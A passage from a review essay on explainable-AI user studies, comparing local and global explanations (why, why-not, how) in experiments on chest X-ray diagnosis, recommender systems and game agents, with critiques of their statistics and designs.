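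The equivalence also weakens the experiments as a test of contrast. Lim and colleagues' why-not answers repeated the conditions that the fact and the foil share, so they were no shorter than the why-answers. A minimal why-not explanation, as Ignatiev and colleagues define it, could name only Elif's pace. "Because her pace is not above 7" is half as long as the why-answer, but it would have omitted the temperature condition, which participants needed for the tests. A shorter why-not answer might therefore have been easier to read but taught participants even less about the tree.

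Contrastive explanations don't always teach people less than why-explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes a study of self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which people given either kind of explanation did not differ significantly in how well they understood the vehicle. Those given contrastive explanations were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or a near miss, a task that involves comparing what happened with what should have happened. The sensor experiments tested people's knowledge of the tree's rules, which a why-explanation states directly.

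### Effort, expectations and the missing how-explanation

Lim and colleagues based their argument that why-not answers are harder on the number of paths. They did not measure effort, and participants did not rate how hard they had to think. The closest measure is the time participants spent on the test questions, which suggests the opposite. Those who had learned from why-answers took 4.3 seconds longer per question than those who had learned from why-not answers, and 9.3 seconds longer than those who had received no explanation.

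But participants could no longer see the explanations when these times were recorded, so the times don't measure how hard the explanations were to read. They probably reflect how much people remembered, since someone who remembers two conditions has to check both against the readings instead of guessing. If so, the slowest group was slow because it had learned the most. Herm later asked participants to rate their effort, which Lim and colleagues had only inferred. Those ratings reversed the order of why-not explanations relative to how-to explanations and no explanation.

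A second limit is that participants had no expectation for the why-not answer to address. Unlike Ana, who hoped for a loan, someone looking at a stranger's sensor readings has no particular reason to expect "exercising" or to wonder why it didn't appear. This puts why-not answers at a disadvantage if their value lies in correcting mistaken expectations.

Surprised participants may not have preferred them, though. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, gave people scenarios about a program that sorts texts into categories and asked what explanation they would like. When the output was what they expected, most wanted none, and the rest wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. When the output was unexpected, people tended to prefer a mechanistic explanation. Their preferences also depended on whether they chose from a list or answered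 in their own words. So surprise seems to change what people want, but they may want to know how the system works rather than be given a simple contrast.

No group in the sensor experiments received a how-explanation. All four kinds of answer concerned particular outputs, but participants were then tested on what they knew about the tree in general. They had to work out how the tree behaved from these answers, and on average they worked out only a little. The obvious alternative would have been to show them the tree. With the invented reading times from the bank example (20 seconds to memorise a test and 6 seconds to read a condition), a person could learn the three tests in Elif's tree in one minute, but would need almost five minutes to read 24 why-answers of two conditions each.

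That comparison favours the how-explanation only if people remember it, and the house-price experiment in *Incremental XAI* gives some reason to doubt that they would. A group that studied the whole tree might have finished sooner but done worse on the tests than the group that saw its rules one example at a time.

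## Chest X-rays: five kinds of explanation and the effort they took

In Herm's study, medical students used why, why-not, how-to, what-else and how explanations of one AI system that reads chest X-rays, and rated their effort. The sensor experiments had included neither a how explanation nor effort ratings. Herm's study is the most direct test so far of the claim that local why and why-not answers take less effort than a global how answer.

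Herm searched five research databases for earlier work and found 2,814 publications that looked relevant, but only 17 dealt with how explanations affect users' mental load. Twelve of these were theoretical, and the other five had mostly compared a single kind of explanation with none.

### Predictions and design

Herm made four predictions:

1. Any explanation lowers mental effort compared with no explanation.
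2. The kinds of explanation differ in how much effort they take.
3. Explanations that take less effort lead to more accurate decisions.
4. Explanations that take less effort lead to faster decisions.

The reason for the first prediction is that an explanation points to the parts of an X-ray that matter, which people would otherwise have to find themselves. The second prediction rests on the argument about scope, but as worded it doesn't specify which kinds of explanation should be easier, so it would have come true even if the how-explanation had been the easiest.

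Herm trained an 11-layer neural network to distinguish X-rays of people with COVID-19 from X-rays of healthy people. The network correctly classified 96.43% of the images in a validation set, but participants never saw this figure. Herm recruited 271 medical students through an online platform for £10 an hour, and analysed 246 of them after excluding those who answered carelessly or failed control questions. Of these, 95 had no experience with AI and only 39 had more than two years.

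The study had a within-subjects design. Each participant diagnosed six X-rays, one without an explanation and one with each of the five kinds, so a student who finds everything hard raises all the averages equally and doesn't distort the comparison. For every kind, Herm had prepared an X-ray of an infected chest and one of a healthy chest, and each participant saw one of the two at random. Next to the X-ray was a version with the explanation drawn on it and a short text on how to read the explanation. In the why condition, for example, a grey area with a black border marked the part of the image relevant to the network's classification.

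Participants decided whether the X-ray showed COVID-19 and then rated their mental effort "during this task" from 1 to 7. Herm also recorded whether they were right and how long they took.

### What participants reported and how well they did

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how much participants varied.

| Explanation | Median effort | Correct diagnoses | Average time | Mental efficiency |
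|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (1.34) | 49% | 72.6 s (26.2) | −0.34 |
| How | 5 (1.15) | 55% | 51.7 s (17.5) | −0.15 |
| How-to | 5 (1.05) | 65% | 49.8 s (16.7) | −0.11 |
| What-else | 4 (1.20) | 68% | 60.1 s (18.5) | −0.08 |
| Why-not | 3 (0.90) | 81% | 38.9 s (15.4) | 0.23 |
| Why | 2 (0.92) | 87% | 34.5 s (10.3) | 0.34 |

The why and why-not explanations did far better than the how explanation on effort, accuracy and time. Why explanations scored six percentage points higher than why-not explanations, about the same gap as in the sensor experiments.

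There were only two possible diagnoses, so guessing would have scored 50%. Without an explanation, 120 of the 246 students were right, so as a group they did no better than guessing. With the how-explanation, 134 were right, and guessing alone would produce a result at least that far from half about one time in six. To see how much each explanation contributed, suppose that every student either recognised the answer or guessed. The 87% for why-answers would then mean that 74% recognised it and half of the remaining 26% guessed correctly. The same calculation gives 62% for why-not answers, 36% for what-else, 30% for how-to and 9% for how.

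The how-to result fits poorly with the argument about scope. A how-to answer is local, yet participants gave it the same median rating as the how-explanation and were only two seconds faster with it. Herm suspects that the X-rays were too complex for how-to answers, which might do better with fewer features or image segments. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lends this some support. It reports that in loan decisions, counterfactual explanations, which are close to how-to answers, lowered cognitive load when the AI's prediction was correct.

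What-else answers cause the opposite problem, because Herm labels them "global", which is doubtful. Under that label, local explanations took 41 seconds on average and global ones 56. If what-else answers count as local, the averages are 46 and 52 seconds, and the local explanations' lead in accuracy grows from 16 to 21 percentage points. The how-explanation is then the only global one in the study, and participants saw it with just two X-rays. A physician checked that the diagnoses were equally difficult, but if those two X-rays were still harder than the others, adding more participants would not have revealed it.

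### The effort of diagnosing and the effort of reading

Participants gave the highest effort rating to the X-ray without an explanation. Since they had no explanation to read, that rating must reflect the work of diagnosing the image. The other five ratings presumably include that work too. Herm defines mental effort as the load of comprehending the explanation to solve the task, but the question participants answered covered the whole task. They may have given a why-answer a low rating because it was easy to read, or because it made the diagnosis easy.

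A rating of effort also depends on how hard people try. *Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Paas and Van Merriënboer, 1994) separates the load that a task imposes from the effort that a person puts into it. In its example of two mazes, the more complex maze always imposes more load, but people may dismiss it and try very hard on the simpler one. They would then report more effort for the simpler maze.

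Giving up can't easily account for the low ratings of the why-answers, because participants who had stopped trying would not have been right 87% of the time. The results for the how-explanation are harder to interpret. Participants finished 21 seconds sooner with it than without any explanation, but they were hardly more accurate. They may have found nothing they could use in it and guessed, or they may have found it clear enough but only become more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Separate ratings of the explanation and the diagnosis would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

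### Mental efficiency

The last column of the table combines effort, accuracy and time into one score. The score goes back to *The Efficiency of Instructional Conditions* (Paas and van Merriënboer, 1993), which compares ways of teaching by students' performance relative to their effort, because a course may produce good test results only when students work very hard.

The two measures have different units. To make them comparable, the method turns each into a *z*-score, which is the distance from the average in standard deviations. A *z*-score of 1 for performance means one standard deviation better than average. Efficiency is then

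*E* = (*z*<sub>performance</sub> − *z*<sub>effort</sub>) / √2

If a course raises performance to 0.8 and students report effort of −0.6, its efficiency is (0.8 + 0.6) / √2, or about 0.99. If performance and effort are both 0.8, the efficiency is zero, because the better results took correspondingly more effort. On a graph of performance against effort, efficiency is zero along the diagonal where the two are equal. The formula divides by √2 because *E* is a point's perpendicular distance from that line, with points below the line counted as negative.

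Educational researchers still use the formula. *Applying Cognitive Load Theory to Improve Instructional Efficiency and Learner Experience*, for example, applies it to training videos for pharmacists, using a six-question quiz to measure performance, which tests what people learned. The medical students, however, could see the explanation while they diagnosed, so their efficiency scores describe how much it helped them, not how much they learned from it.

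Herm adds time to the formula by multiplying it with performance:

*E* = (*z*<sub>performance</sub> × *z*<sub>speed</sub> − *z*<sub>effort</sub>) / √2

Here *z*<sub>speed</sub> is the *z*-score for time with its sign reversed, so faster participants get higher values. Herold (2023) gives the formula in the same form in a set of seminar slides, *Effects of XAI on Perception, Trust, and Acceptance*.

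Multiplying is a mistake, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The table shows four imaginary participants who all report average effort, so *z*<sub>effort</sub> is 0. The last column adds speed instead of multiplying, and divides by √3 because there are now three measures.

| Participant | *z*<sub>performance</sub> | *z*<sub>speed</sub> | Efficiency by multiplying | Efficiency by adding |
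|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and fast | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| Accurate but slow | 1 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Inaccurate but fast | −1 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Inaccurate and slow | −1 | −1 | 0.71 | −1.15 |

With multiplication, the best and worst participants get the same score. Participants without an explanation were slower and less accurate than average, so the formula as printed tends to make their performance look better than it was.

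This problem doesn't affect the top and bottom of the ranking. Why-answers were best on effort, accuracy and time, why-not answers were second on all three, and having no explanation was worst. Any formula that gives higher scores for accuracy, speed and low effort will rank them in that order. How-to answers also had better accuracy and time than the how-explanation, with equal median effort. Only the place of the what-else answers depends on the formula, since participants found them easier than how-to answers and were slightly more accurate with them, but took ten seconds longer. The efficiency scores therefore add little to the three measures they combine. They also don't support the general statement that local explanations were the most efficient, because how-to answers scored slightly below what-else answers.

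### What the statistical tests can support

Herm accepted all four predictions. For the first, five tests compared each kind of explanation with no explanation, and all gave very small *p*-values. These were Kruskal-Wallis tests, which are meant for separate groups of people, whereas here the same people gave all the ratings. The differences are so large that a test for paired ratings would very probably lead to the same conclusion.

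The evidence for the second prediction is weaker than it looks. Herm ran a Friedman test, which ranks each participant's ratings and checks whether the average ranks are all the same. A significant result shows that at least one kind of explanation differs from another, but not that they all differ from each other. How and how-to had the same median, and the paper reports no test of that pair or of why against how, the pair that matters most for the argument. Why and how, with medians of 2 and 5, almost certainly differ. A direct test would have been useful for why and why-not, which had medians of 2 and 3.

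For the third prediction, Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy, with a *p*-value of 0.024. The correlation appears to compare the seven levels of the effort scale with the percentage of correct answers at each level. Seven data points would give that *p*-value, whereas the same correlation across all 1,476 ratings would give one of practically zero. Averaging by level gives a level with 46 ratings the same weight as one with 346. It also hides the variation among individuals, so the correlation may overstate how closely the effort a student reported was related to whether they got the task right.

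Even the pattern across the seven levels could arise without effort affecting accuracy. Suppose that accuracy depended only on the explanation, so that students had an 87% chance of being right with a why-answer and a 49% chance without an explanation, however much effort they reported. If most of the low effort ratings came from the why-answers and most of the high ones from the X-ray without an explanation, accuracy would still fall as effort rose. A better test would compare students who had the same kind of explanation, to see whether those who found it easier were more often right.

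The pattern also fails for participants who rated their effort as "extremely low", who were not the most accurate. Herm attributes this either to the small number of such ratings or to carelessness when a task demands too little. For the fourth prediction, the correlation between effort and time was weaker, at 0.45.

### Whether the explanation fits the task

Cognitive fit theory suggests a reason for the results that has little to do with scope. Iris Vessey developed it in 1991 to explain why graphs did better in some experiments and tables in others. A line graph is better for seeing whether sales are rising, while a table is better for looking up the exact figure for March. According to TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*, an entry in an online reference work, people whose information matches their task can use it without first transforming it in their heads. A poor match raises mental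 effort and so makes performance worse, according to the summary of the theory in *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022).

Herm uses this theory to predict that a badly chosen explanation will lead to poor performance. But the theory also implies that the best explanation depends on the task, and participants had only one task, which was to decide whether a given chest X-ray showed COVID-19. A why-explanation marks a region of that X-ray, which shows participants where to look, whereas a how-explanation describes the network in general.

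A how-explanation would have been enough for the loan tree, because a clerk can take any applicant through its five lines and arrive at the output, but nobody can take an X-ray through an 11-layer neural network by hand. A general account of the network can describe what it tends to respond to, but the student still has to look at the image and decide. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) points out that people won't use an explanation that doesn't help with the task.

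Fit also accounts for the middle of the ranking better than scope does. A how-to answer describes a chest that would have received a different output, while the student needs to know about the chest as it is. What-else answers let the student compare an X-ray with similar ones, which is a reasonable way to make a diagnosis. Looking at several images takes time, and participants were slower with what-else answers than with any other kind. This reasoning comes after the results, though, and it is usually possible to find some reason why the top-ranked kind was a good fit.

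*Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (Herm, 2023), the doctoral thesis that contains the X-ray study, also reports earlier work with a similar result. Experts solved problems with the help of various models, including a neural network that came with both local and global explanations. In the highest-stakes scenario, those who chose the neural network relied mainly on the local explanations. The thesis suggests that a model's overall logic is less relevant when the decision concerns a single case.

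An experiment with a second task could distinguish between the two accounts. Half of the participants would diagnose X-rays, and the other half would answer questions about the network, such as which areas of the lung usually affect its output most. If local explanations are easier because of their scope, a why-answer should take less effort than a how-explanation in both tasks. If they are easier because they fit the task of diagnosis, the how-explanation should take less effort in the second task.

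The design also put the how-explanation at a disadvantage because people used it only once, so they had no later cases in which to benefit from the effort of learning it. Herm acknowledges that how and what-else explanations might do better among people who have had training or use such a system regularly.

### Understanding the network and catching its errors

The study measured whether students diagnosed the patient correctly, but not whether they understood the network. These can differ when the network is wrong. Suppose it classifies a healthy chest as infected because of a shadow cast by a piece of equipment. A student who understands the network will expect it to output "infected" but should still answer "healthy". The study recorded only the student's diagnosis, and not their prediction of the network's output, which would show whether they understood it.

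The network may not have misclassified any X-rays in the experiment. The five kinds of explanation came with ten X-rays in total, and the paper doesn't report whether the network got any of them wrong. If Herm had drawn the X-rays at random, a network that is right 96.43% of the time would have had about a 70% chance of classifying all ten correctly (0.9643 to the power of 10). We therefore can't tell from the results whether a why-answer helps people notice an error or makes them more likely to repeat it.

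Herm suspects the latter, and warns that simple explanations such as why-answers may encourage over-reliance, particularly among novices. This is a guess, because the study didn't measure reliance. The warning matters because students who copied the network's answer would also show high accuracy and low effort. If they did copy, they didn't always do so, since even with why-answers they were less accurate (87%) than the network was on its validation images.

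Other researchers have tested understanding more directly. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and Wang (2026) asked people to predict an AI's decisions about tabular data, with or without explanations of which features mattered. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) describes a similar test with images that people find easy to classify. Without an explanation, participants expected the AI to be right in 73% of trials. With explanations, their predictions matched the AI's output more often when it was wrong and slightly less often when it was right. A version with X-rays would have to include images that the network misclassified and ask students to predict its output.

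### More detail for breast-cancer clinicians

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found that effort neither rose nor fell steadily as explanations became more detailed. They asked 28 clinicians in the United States, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. Effort should rise steadily with detail if less information always means less effort, and it might fall steadily if explanations make a diagnosis easier.

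The clinicians went through five stages of ten images each. They had no help in the first stage. In the second they saw only a diagnosis suggested by an AI system that was right about 81% of the time, and in each later stage they saw more detail. After each stage they rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales. The table compares the last three stages with the second.

| What the clinicians saw besides the suggestion | Change in mental demand | Change in stress |
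|---|---|---|
| The probability of each diagnosis | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| The probabilities and the suspected location of the tumour | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked | −0.11 | +0.21 |

None of the changes in mental demand was statistically significant, but the researchers conclude that the most detailed display was more demanding. It was rated only 0.07 points more demanding than the display before it, which is far too small a difference to support that conclusion, and still slightly less demanding than the plain suggestion.

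The rise in stress when the tumour's location appeared was significant, with a *p*-value of 0.015. But the table has six comparisons, and six independent tests have about a 26% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05 when there are no real effects. The usual correction for six tests would require a value below about 0.008. All the clinicians also went through the stages in the same order, so they had already seen 40 images when they reached the last stage. Practice or tiredness may have changed their ratings by then, with practice lowering them and tiredness raising them. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

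Rezaeian and colleagues also looked at how the system's stated confidence affected decisions. When confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted the suggestion less, agreed with it less and took longer. When it was 90% or more, their accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than without a confidence score, which the researchers attributed to over-reliance. The evidence for over-reliance is thin, because the estimated drop was larger when confidence was low (8.7 points), although that drop was not significant.

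All the explanations in this study were local, so it can't show whether local ones are easier than global ones. It is useful beside the X-ray study because its clinicians compared AI suggestions with and without an explanation. In the X-ray study, the medical students scored 49% without an explanation, so they can hardly have been following a network that is right 96% of the time, and were in effect diagnosing unaided. Some of the drop in effort from 6 to 2 may therefore have come from getting any help with the diagnosis, rather than from having the network explained.

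A third experiment, reported in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, also found that task load hardly depended on which explanation people received. Its 213 participants received one of three formats, which included rules and visual displays. The formats did not differ significantly in overall task load or in any of its six parts. All three presented information about the same optimisation task, whereas the five explanations of the X-ray network answered different questions, only some of which helped with a diagnosis.

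## Two recommenders: what explaining the whole system costs and buys

Users of a recommender system, a program that suggests songs or articles, get new suggestions all the time, so they have more chances to benefit from learning how it works than the medical students did. They can often correct the program when its suggestions are poor, and knowing how it works may help them tell it what they want. Two research groups have tested this, one with music and one with research papers.

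### Soundness and completeness

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) say an explanation can fall short in soundness or completeness. Soundness is the extent to which its statements about the system are true, and completeness is how much of the system it covers.

If the bank publishes only the three lines of the loan tree that deal with people who have no missed payment, its explanation is sound but incomplete. If it instead announces that anyone who owes €20,000 or less will get a loan, the explanation is unsound, because the tree rejects such people when they have missed a payment and earn less than €60,000. Ana's why-answer is sound but very incomplete as an account of the whole tree, as are most why-answers.

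The researchers built a music recommender that works in two stages. A listener names five artists, and the program searches the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose taste is closest to the listener's. It picks 20 artists those users often play and takes the 25 most popular songs by each. In the second stage, 100 decision trees vote on whether the listener will like each of these 500 songs, using features such as tempo, loudness and energy. The program then plays up to eight of the songs with the most votes.

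The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, each received one of four versions of the explanation on paper:

| Version | People | Why this song? | Similar listeners shown | Program's certainty | Flowchart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 5 | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
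| Sound but incomplete | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | 4 | A single test of one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone also had a full list of the features the program could use. The flowchart is a how-explanation, and the sheets about songs and artists are why-explanations. All four groups had why-explanations, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a how-explanation.

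### Who understood the music recommender

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it. The researchers counted correct and incorrect statements in these answers and in a final questionnaire. For example, it was correct to say that loudness mattered and incorrect to say that the singer's tone of voice did. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

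They had expected the sound and complete version to overload people and the medium version to offer the best balance. Instead, people with the sound and complete version got three of the top four scores, the highest of which was 8.4. Most people with the medium version were near the bottom.

With such small groups, this could be luck. If the version made no difference, the four people with the sound and complete version would take at least three of the top four places about 2% of the time. But the researchers hadn't predicted that this version would win, so the relevant chance is that any of the four versions would do so well, which is about 12%.

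The scoring also put the medium version at a disadvantage. Participants lost points for saying that the program followed a single path through one decision tree, which is what the medium version's song sheet showed, so someone who had learned the sheet perfectly could have lost points by repeating it. This is a reasonable way to measure knowledge of the recommender, but low scores may reflect a misleading sheet rather than a failure to understand it.

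The two sound versions make the clearest comparison because they explained the choice of songs in the same way. People who used the complete version had the best mental models in the study, while those who used the incomplete one had some of the worst. Unless this difference is due to chance, it must come from the flowchart, the ten additional similar listeners or the certainty score. The certainty score probably had little effect, since only two participants mentioned it, once each.

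Kulesza and colleagues also report that fewer people understood how the program chose artists when the explanation was sounder. They suspect that the complicated song sheets drew attention away from the flowchart. People with sound explanations looked at the flowchart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people with the unsound one. But only half of the people with sound explanations had a flowchart. If the average of 0.8 includes the other half, those who had one looked at it about 1.6 times, slightly more often than the group with the unsound explanation. The missing flowcharts may also be why fewer people with sound explanations understood how the program chose artists.

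Whichever version they had, participants found it easier to name features than to describe the process. They referred to the song sheet for almost every song and seldom to the flowchart. Yet when they did use the flowchart, half of them described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. They may have neglected the flowchart partly because only the song sheet changed during the session. The researchers suggest starting with a concrete explanation and letting people move from it to the general one.

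### Whether participants thought it was worth the effort

The researchers estimated the benefits by asking participants whether the time and effort would be worthwhile if the recommendations improved, and whether they would spend as long learning about other recommenders. They estimated the costs by adding up ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, then subtracted the costs from the benefits.

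Both complete versions scored higher on this measure than the medium and incomplete ones. The complete but unsound version scored highest, with more than three times the score of the medium or the incomplete version. The order is more informative than the ratio, because the score is calculated by subtracting three ratings from two others and so has no natural zero. If people simply wanted less to read, we would expect the opposite order.

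According to the paper's abstract, people also experienced more mental demand when soundness was very low. This is plausible, since a listener who is repeatedly told that only loudness mattered has to work out why the songs don't seem to fit that explanation. One participant couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and never energy. But the paper gives no separate figures for mental demand, and the complete versions, including the unsound one, had the lowest perceived costs, which include mental demand. The claim also rests on only four people, so it is weak evidence that oversimplified explanations are tiring.

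The evidence on trust is somewhat clearer. The three lowest trust scores came from the group given the unsound explanation, whose members also wrongly doubted that it was complete. Kulesza and colleagues recommend giving up soundness before completeness for users who find a full explanation too much trouble. That may be acceptable for song recommendations, but a rejected loan applicant who acts on an untrue explanation could lose money.

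### Fifteen minutes of teaching and five days of use

The same group had already tested a how-explanation on more people. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio program that they could correct, for example by telling it to avoid a certain style. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on how to use it. About half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it decided which artists were similar and where it got its information about songs.

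Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best produce a given change in the music. Each answer counted as +1 or −1, multiplied by a confidence level from 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 to 24. The group with the extra lesson scored significantly higher, and did so again when participants returned on the fifth day.

Using the program for five days didn't significantly change the scores of people without the extra lesson. But their average confidence that they understood it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as in the group with the lesson (5.3).

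The two groups did not differ significantly in task load on the fifth day. Participants without the extra lesson tended to describe the program as "overwhelming" and "complex", while complaints from those who had the lesson included "simplistic". So knowing more about the program doesn't seem to have made it more tiring to use. But participants rated their load after days of listening, so the ratings may be a poor measure of how hard the lesson itself was.

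The practical benefit is less certain than the gain in understanding. The group with the extra lesson was not significantly more satisfied with the music, and people with better mental models were not more likely to say that correcting the program was worth the effort. People whose mental models improved more during the five days found it more worthwhile, but this improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in answers.

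### A few terms per paper or a list of 80

Unlike the music studies, *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) directly compared local explanations, a global one and both together. The study used Semantic Sanity, a recommender that creates feeds of computer-science papers and gives each of 15,000 terms a weight for the feed. The global explanation listed the 80 terms most closely related to the feed, and a local explanation listed the two to four terms that contributed most to a particular paper's recommendation.

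A term's contribution to a paper's score is its weight in the feed multiplied by its TF-IDF value, which is high when the term is common in that paper but rare in others. Suppose "misinformation" has a weight of 3 and "twitter" a weight of 2. In a paper that mainly discusses Twitter, their TF-IDF values might be 0.1 and 0.6. "Twitter" then contributes 1.2 and "misinformation" 0.3, so the local explanation would put "twitter" first even though the global list puts "misinformation" first.

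In an exploratory study, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes making a feed on a topic of their choice as relevant as possible. They could like or dislike papers and raise or lower the importance of terms. Half used the local and the global explanations in separate sessions, and the other half had both at once.

Participants with both kinds of explanation agreed more strongly than those with only the global explanation (*p* = 0.015) or only the local ones (*p* = 0.030) that they could explain how the feed should change. They also wanted the local explanations to stick more closely to the highest-rated terms (*p* = 0.038). The program varied the local terms at random so that users would see more terms they could adjust, but this variation is less useful to someone who has the global list. However, none of the study's results was significant after correction for the number of tests.

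The finding about improving the feed also relies on participants' ratings of whether they could explain the change, not on explanations they gave, a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't fix. In a second, controlled study with 30 researchers, Radensky and colleagues asked participants to write such an explanation for a software developer, but discarded the answers because people had misunderstood the task. They also repeated the rating question in slightly different words, and this time found no significant difference between the explanations being compared. One possible reason is that the feeds in the second study were about assigned topics, so participants may have had less idea of what they wanted.

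In the exploratory study, nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, and only one said they hadn't used the global list. Four used the list to keep the feed from favouring particular authors or topics, and two found the local explanations helpful when an unexpected paper turned out to be interesting. The screen design may partly explain the preference for the list. People with both kinds of explanation could open only one local explanation at a time, and opened 2.7 on average, compared with 9.3 for people who had only local ones.

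### Finding the recommender's mistakes

The controlled study mainly tested whether explanations help people spot errors. A false positive is an irrelevant paper that the program recommends, and a false negative is a relevant one that it misses. Participants labelled six recommended papers as relevant or irrelevant and rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 7. Three of the six were false positives. Each rating was added to the participant's score if the label was right and subtracted if it was wrong, so scores could range from −42 to 42. Participants also predicted how the program would rank three other papers, one of which was a false negative that it would put last.

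Radensky and colleagues expected local explanations to help with false positives and the global explanation to help with false negatives, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

Differences did appear in speed, but only for one of the two feeds, which was about misinformation on social media:

| Task | Slower | Faster | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding false positives | Both explanations | Global only | 0.020 |
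| Finding false positives | Both explanations | Local only | 0.045 |
| Finding false negatives | Both explanations | Global only | 0.018 |
| Finding false negatives | Local only | Global only | 0.135 |

The groups compared had seven or eight people each, and the researchers hadn't planned to analyse time. The other feed, about educational technology, showed no such pattern. In a follow-up with time limits, no kind of explanation clearly made people better at finding errors. For false positives, people given only local explanations were also faster than those given both kinds, so the delay probably came from having more to read rather than from the scope of the explanation.

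The case for the global list is stronger for false negatives. The misinformation feed had mistakenly narrowed to papers about the coronavirus, so it missed papers about other kinds of misinformation. Someone who sees "covid" near the top of the global list can guess this at once. With local explanations, they would have to notice that the same term keeps appearing under different papers. In everyday use, they would also have no explanation for a missed paper, because it wouldn't be in the feed. They could ask why the program did not recommend it, but only if they already knew it existed.

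The same argument explains why the list may have been less help with the other feed. That feed concentrated on ethnic diversity and missed papers about gender. Terms such as "cultural" belonged in the list, but terms about gender were absent, and an absent term is harder to notice than one that doesn't belong.

### Explaining a Pac-Man player

A global explanation can also consist of examples. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, showed 133 people short video clips of three AI agents that played Pac-Man with different goals. Some people saw clips of typical moments, and others saw varied clips of important moments, in which the agent's choice greatly affected its expected reward. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, local explanations that highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's decision. When asked which objects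 mattered most to each agent, people without the maps scored 2.5 on average after seeing important moments and 1.5 after typical ones. With the maps, the averages were 2.55 and 0.73. The choice of clips affected scores significantly, but adding the maps had no significant effect. The published results don't establish that people did best with both kinds of explanation, although Radensky and colleagues cite an early version of the study as showing this. They also don't show that global explanations beat local ones, because nobody saw the maps alone.

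Many participants ignored the maps or found them confusing, so the maps may have been a poor test of local explanations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with bar charts of how much reward the agent expected from each source, such as eating a power pill or eating a ghost. It tested the charts with 159 people on Pac-Man and 127 on a driving simulation. The charts significantly improved people's judgments of what the agents preferred in both, while showing important moments helped only in Pac-Man. Showing the charts with important moments was not significantly better overall than showing them with randomly chosen moments.

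The researchers acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized, and the charts showed the expected rewards side by side. A local explanation can apparently teach people something general about a system when it shows the quantity they are asked about. Although the charts improved accuracy, they did not make people more satisfied or more confident in their answers than the clips of important moments did.

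### Showing the detail in steps

If a full explanation helps but is a lot to take in, a designer can show a short one first and the rest on request. This approach, called progressive disclosure, goes back to early computer interfaces such as the Xerox Star's. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposes it for AI systems. A medical program, for instance, could show a risk score with a one-sentence reason, then similar patients and their outcomes if the user asks for more. The designers of a tutoring system took a related approach in *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), leaving some things out and giving why-explanations priority over how-explanations to avoid overwhelming students.

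Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested progressive disclosure with 32 people. Their explanations described an AI system's training data, such as how developers had collected it and what it contained. This information is about the whole system, but it isn't a how-explanation. They compared a summary with a detailed version, each with and without progressive disclosure.

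People trusted the system more, considered it fairer and felt that they understood it better after reading the detailed version. They also preferred it, even though it significantly increased their cognitive load. The load was still moderate, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, according to the same researchers' workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026). Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the load, but people felt that they learned more with it.

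A project page on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, describes the study differently. According to the page, progressive disclosure kept the load of the detailed version close to that of the summary, and participants preferred the summaries. The published paper's abstract and the workshop paper agree with each other and contradict the page on both points, so they are more reliable.

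Hiding detail may not help, partly because people know it is there. In *Better Together?* (2024), novices used an AI system's explanations, which had several levels of detail, and just knowing how much information there was seemed to overwhelm some of them. Several answered questions by intuition instead of searching the explanations. Some participants also found the information that mattered most to them on the third and most detailed level, so a designer who hides detail has to guess which parts people can do without.

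Anik and Bunt's results are better evidence of how people felt than of what they understood. They tried to measure understanding by asking participants to list the system's advantages and disadvantages, but they consider this a limited test because people can draw different, equally defensible conclusions from the same information. They also noticed that participants skipped parts of the detailed explanations. Someone who skips parts of a long explanation may feel well informed because of its length, but miss the part that would have changed their mind.

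## Medical and criminal risk scores: what people wrongly infer from each scope

Risk scores estimate how likely someone is to fall ill, default on a loan or commit another crime. Several experiments with these scores have compared how well people think they understand an explanation with how well they do on questions that have right answers.

### Steady ratings and rising errors

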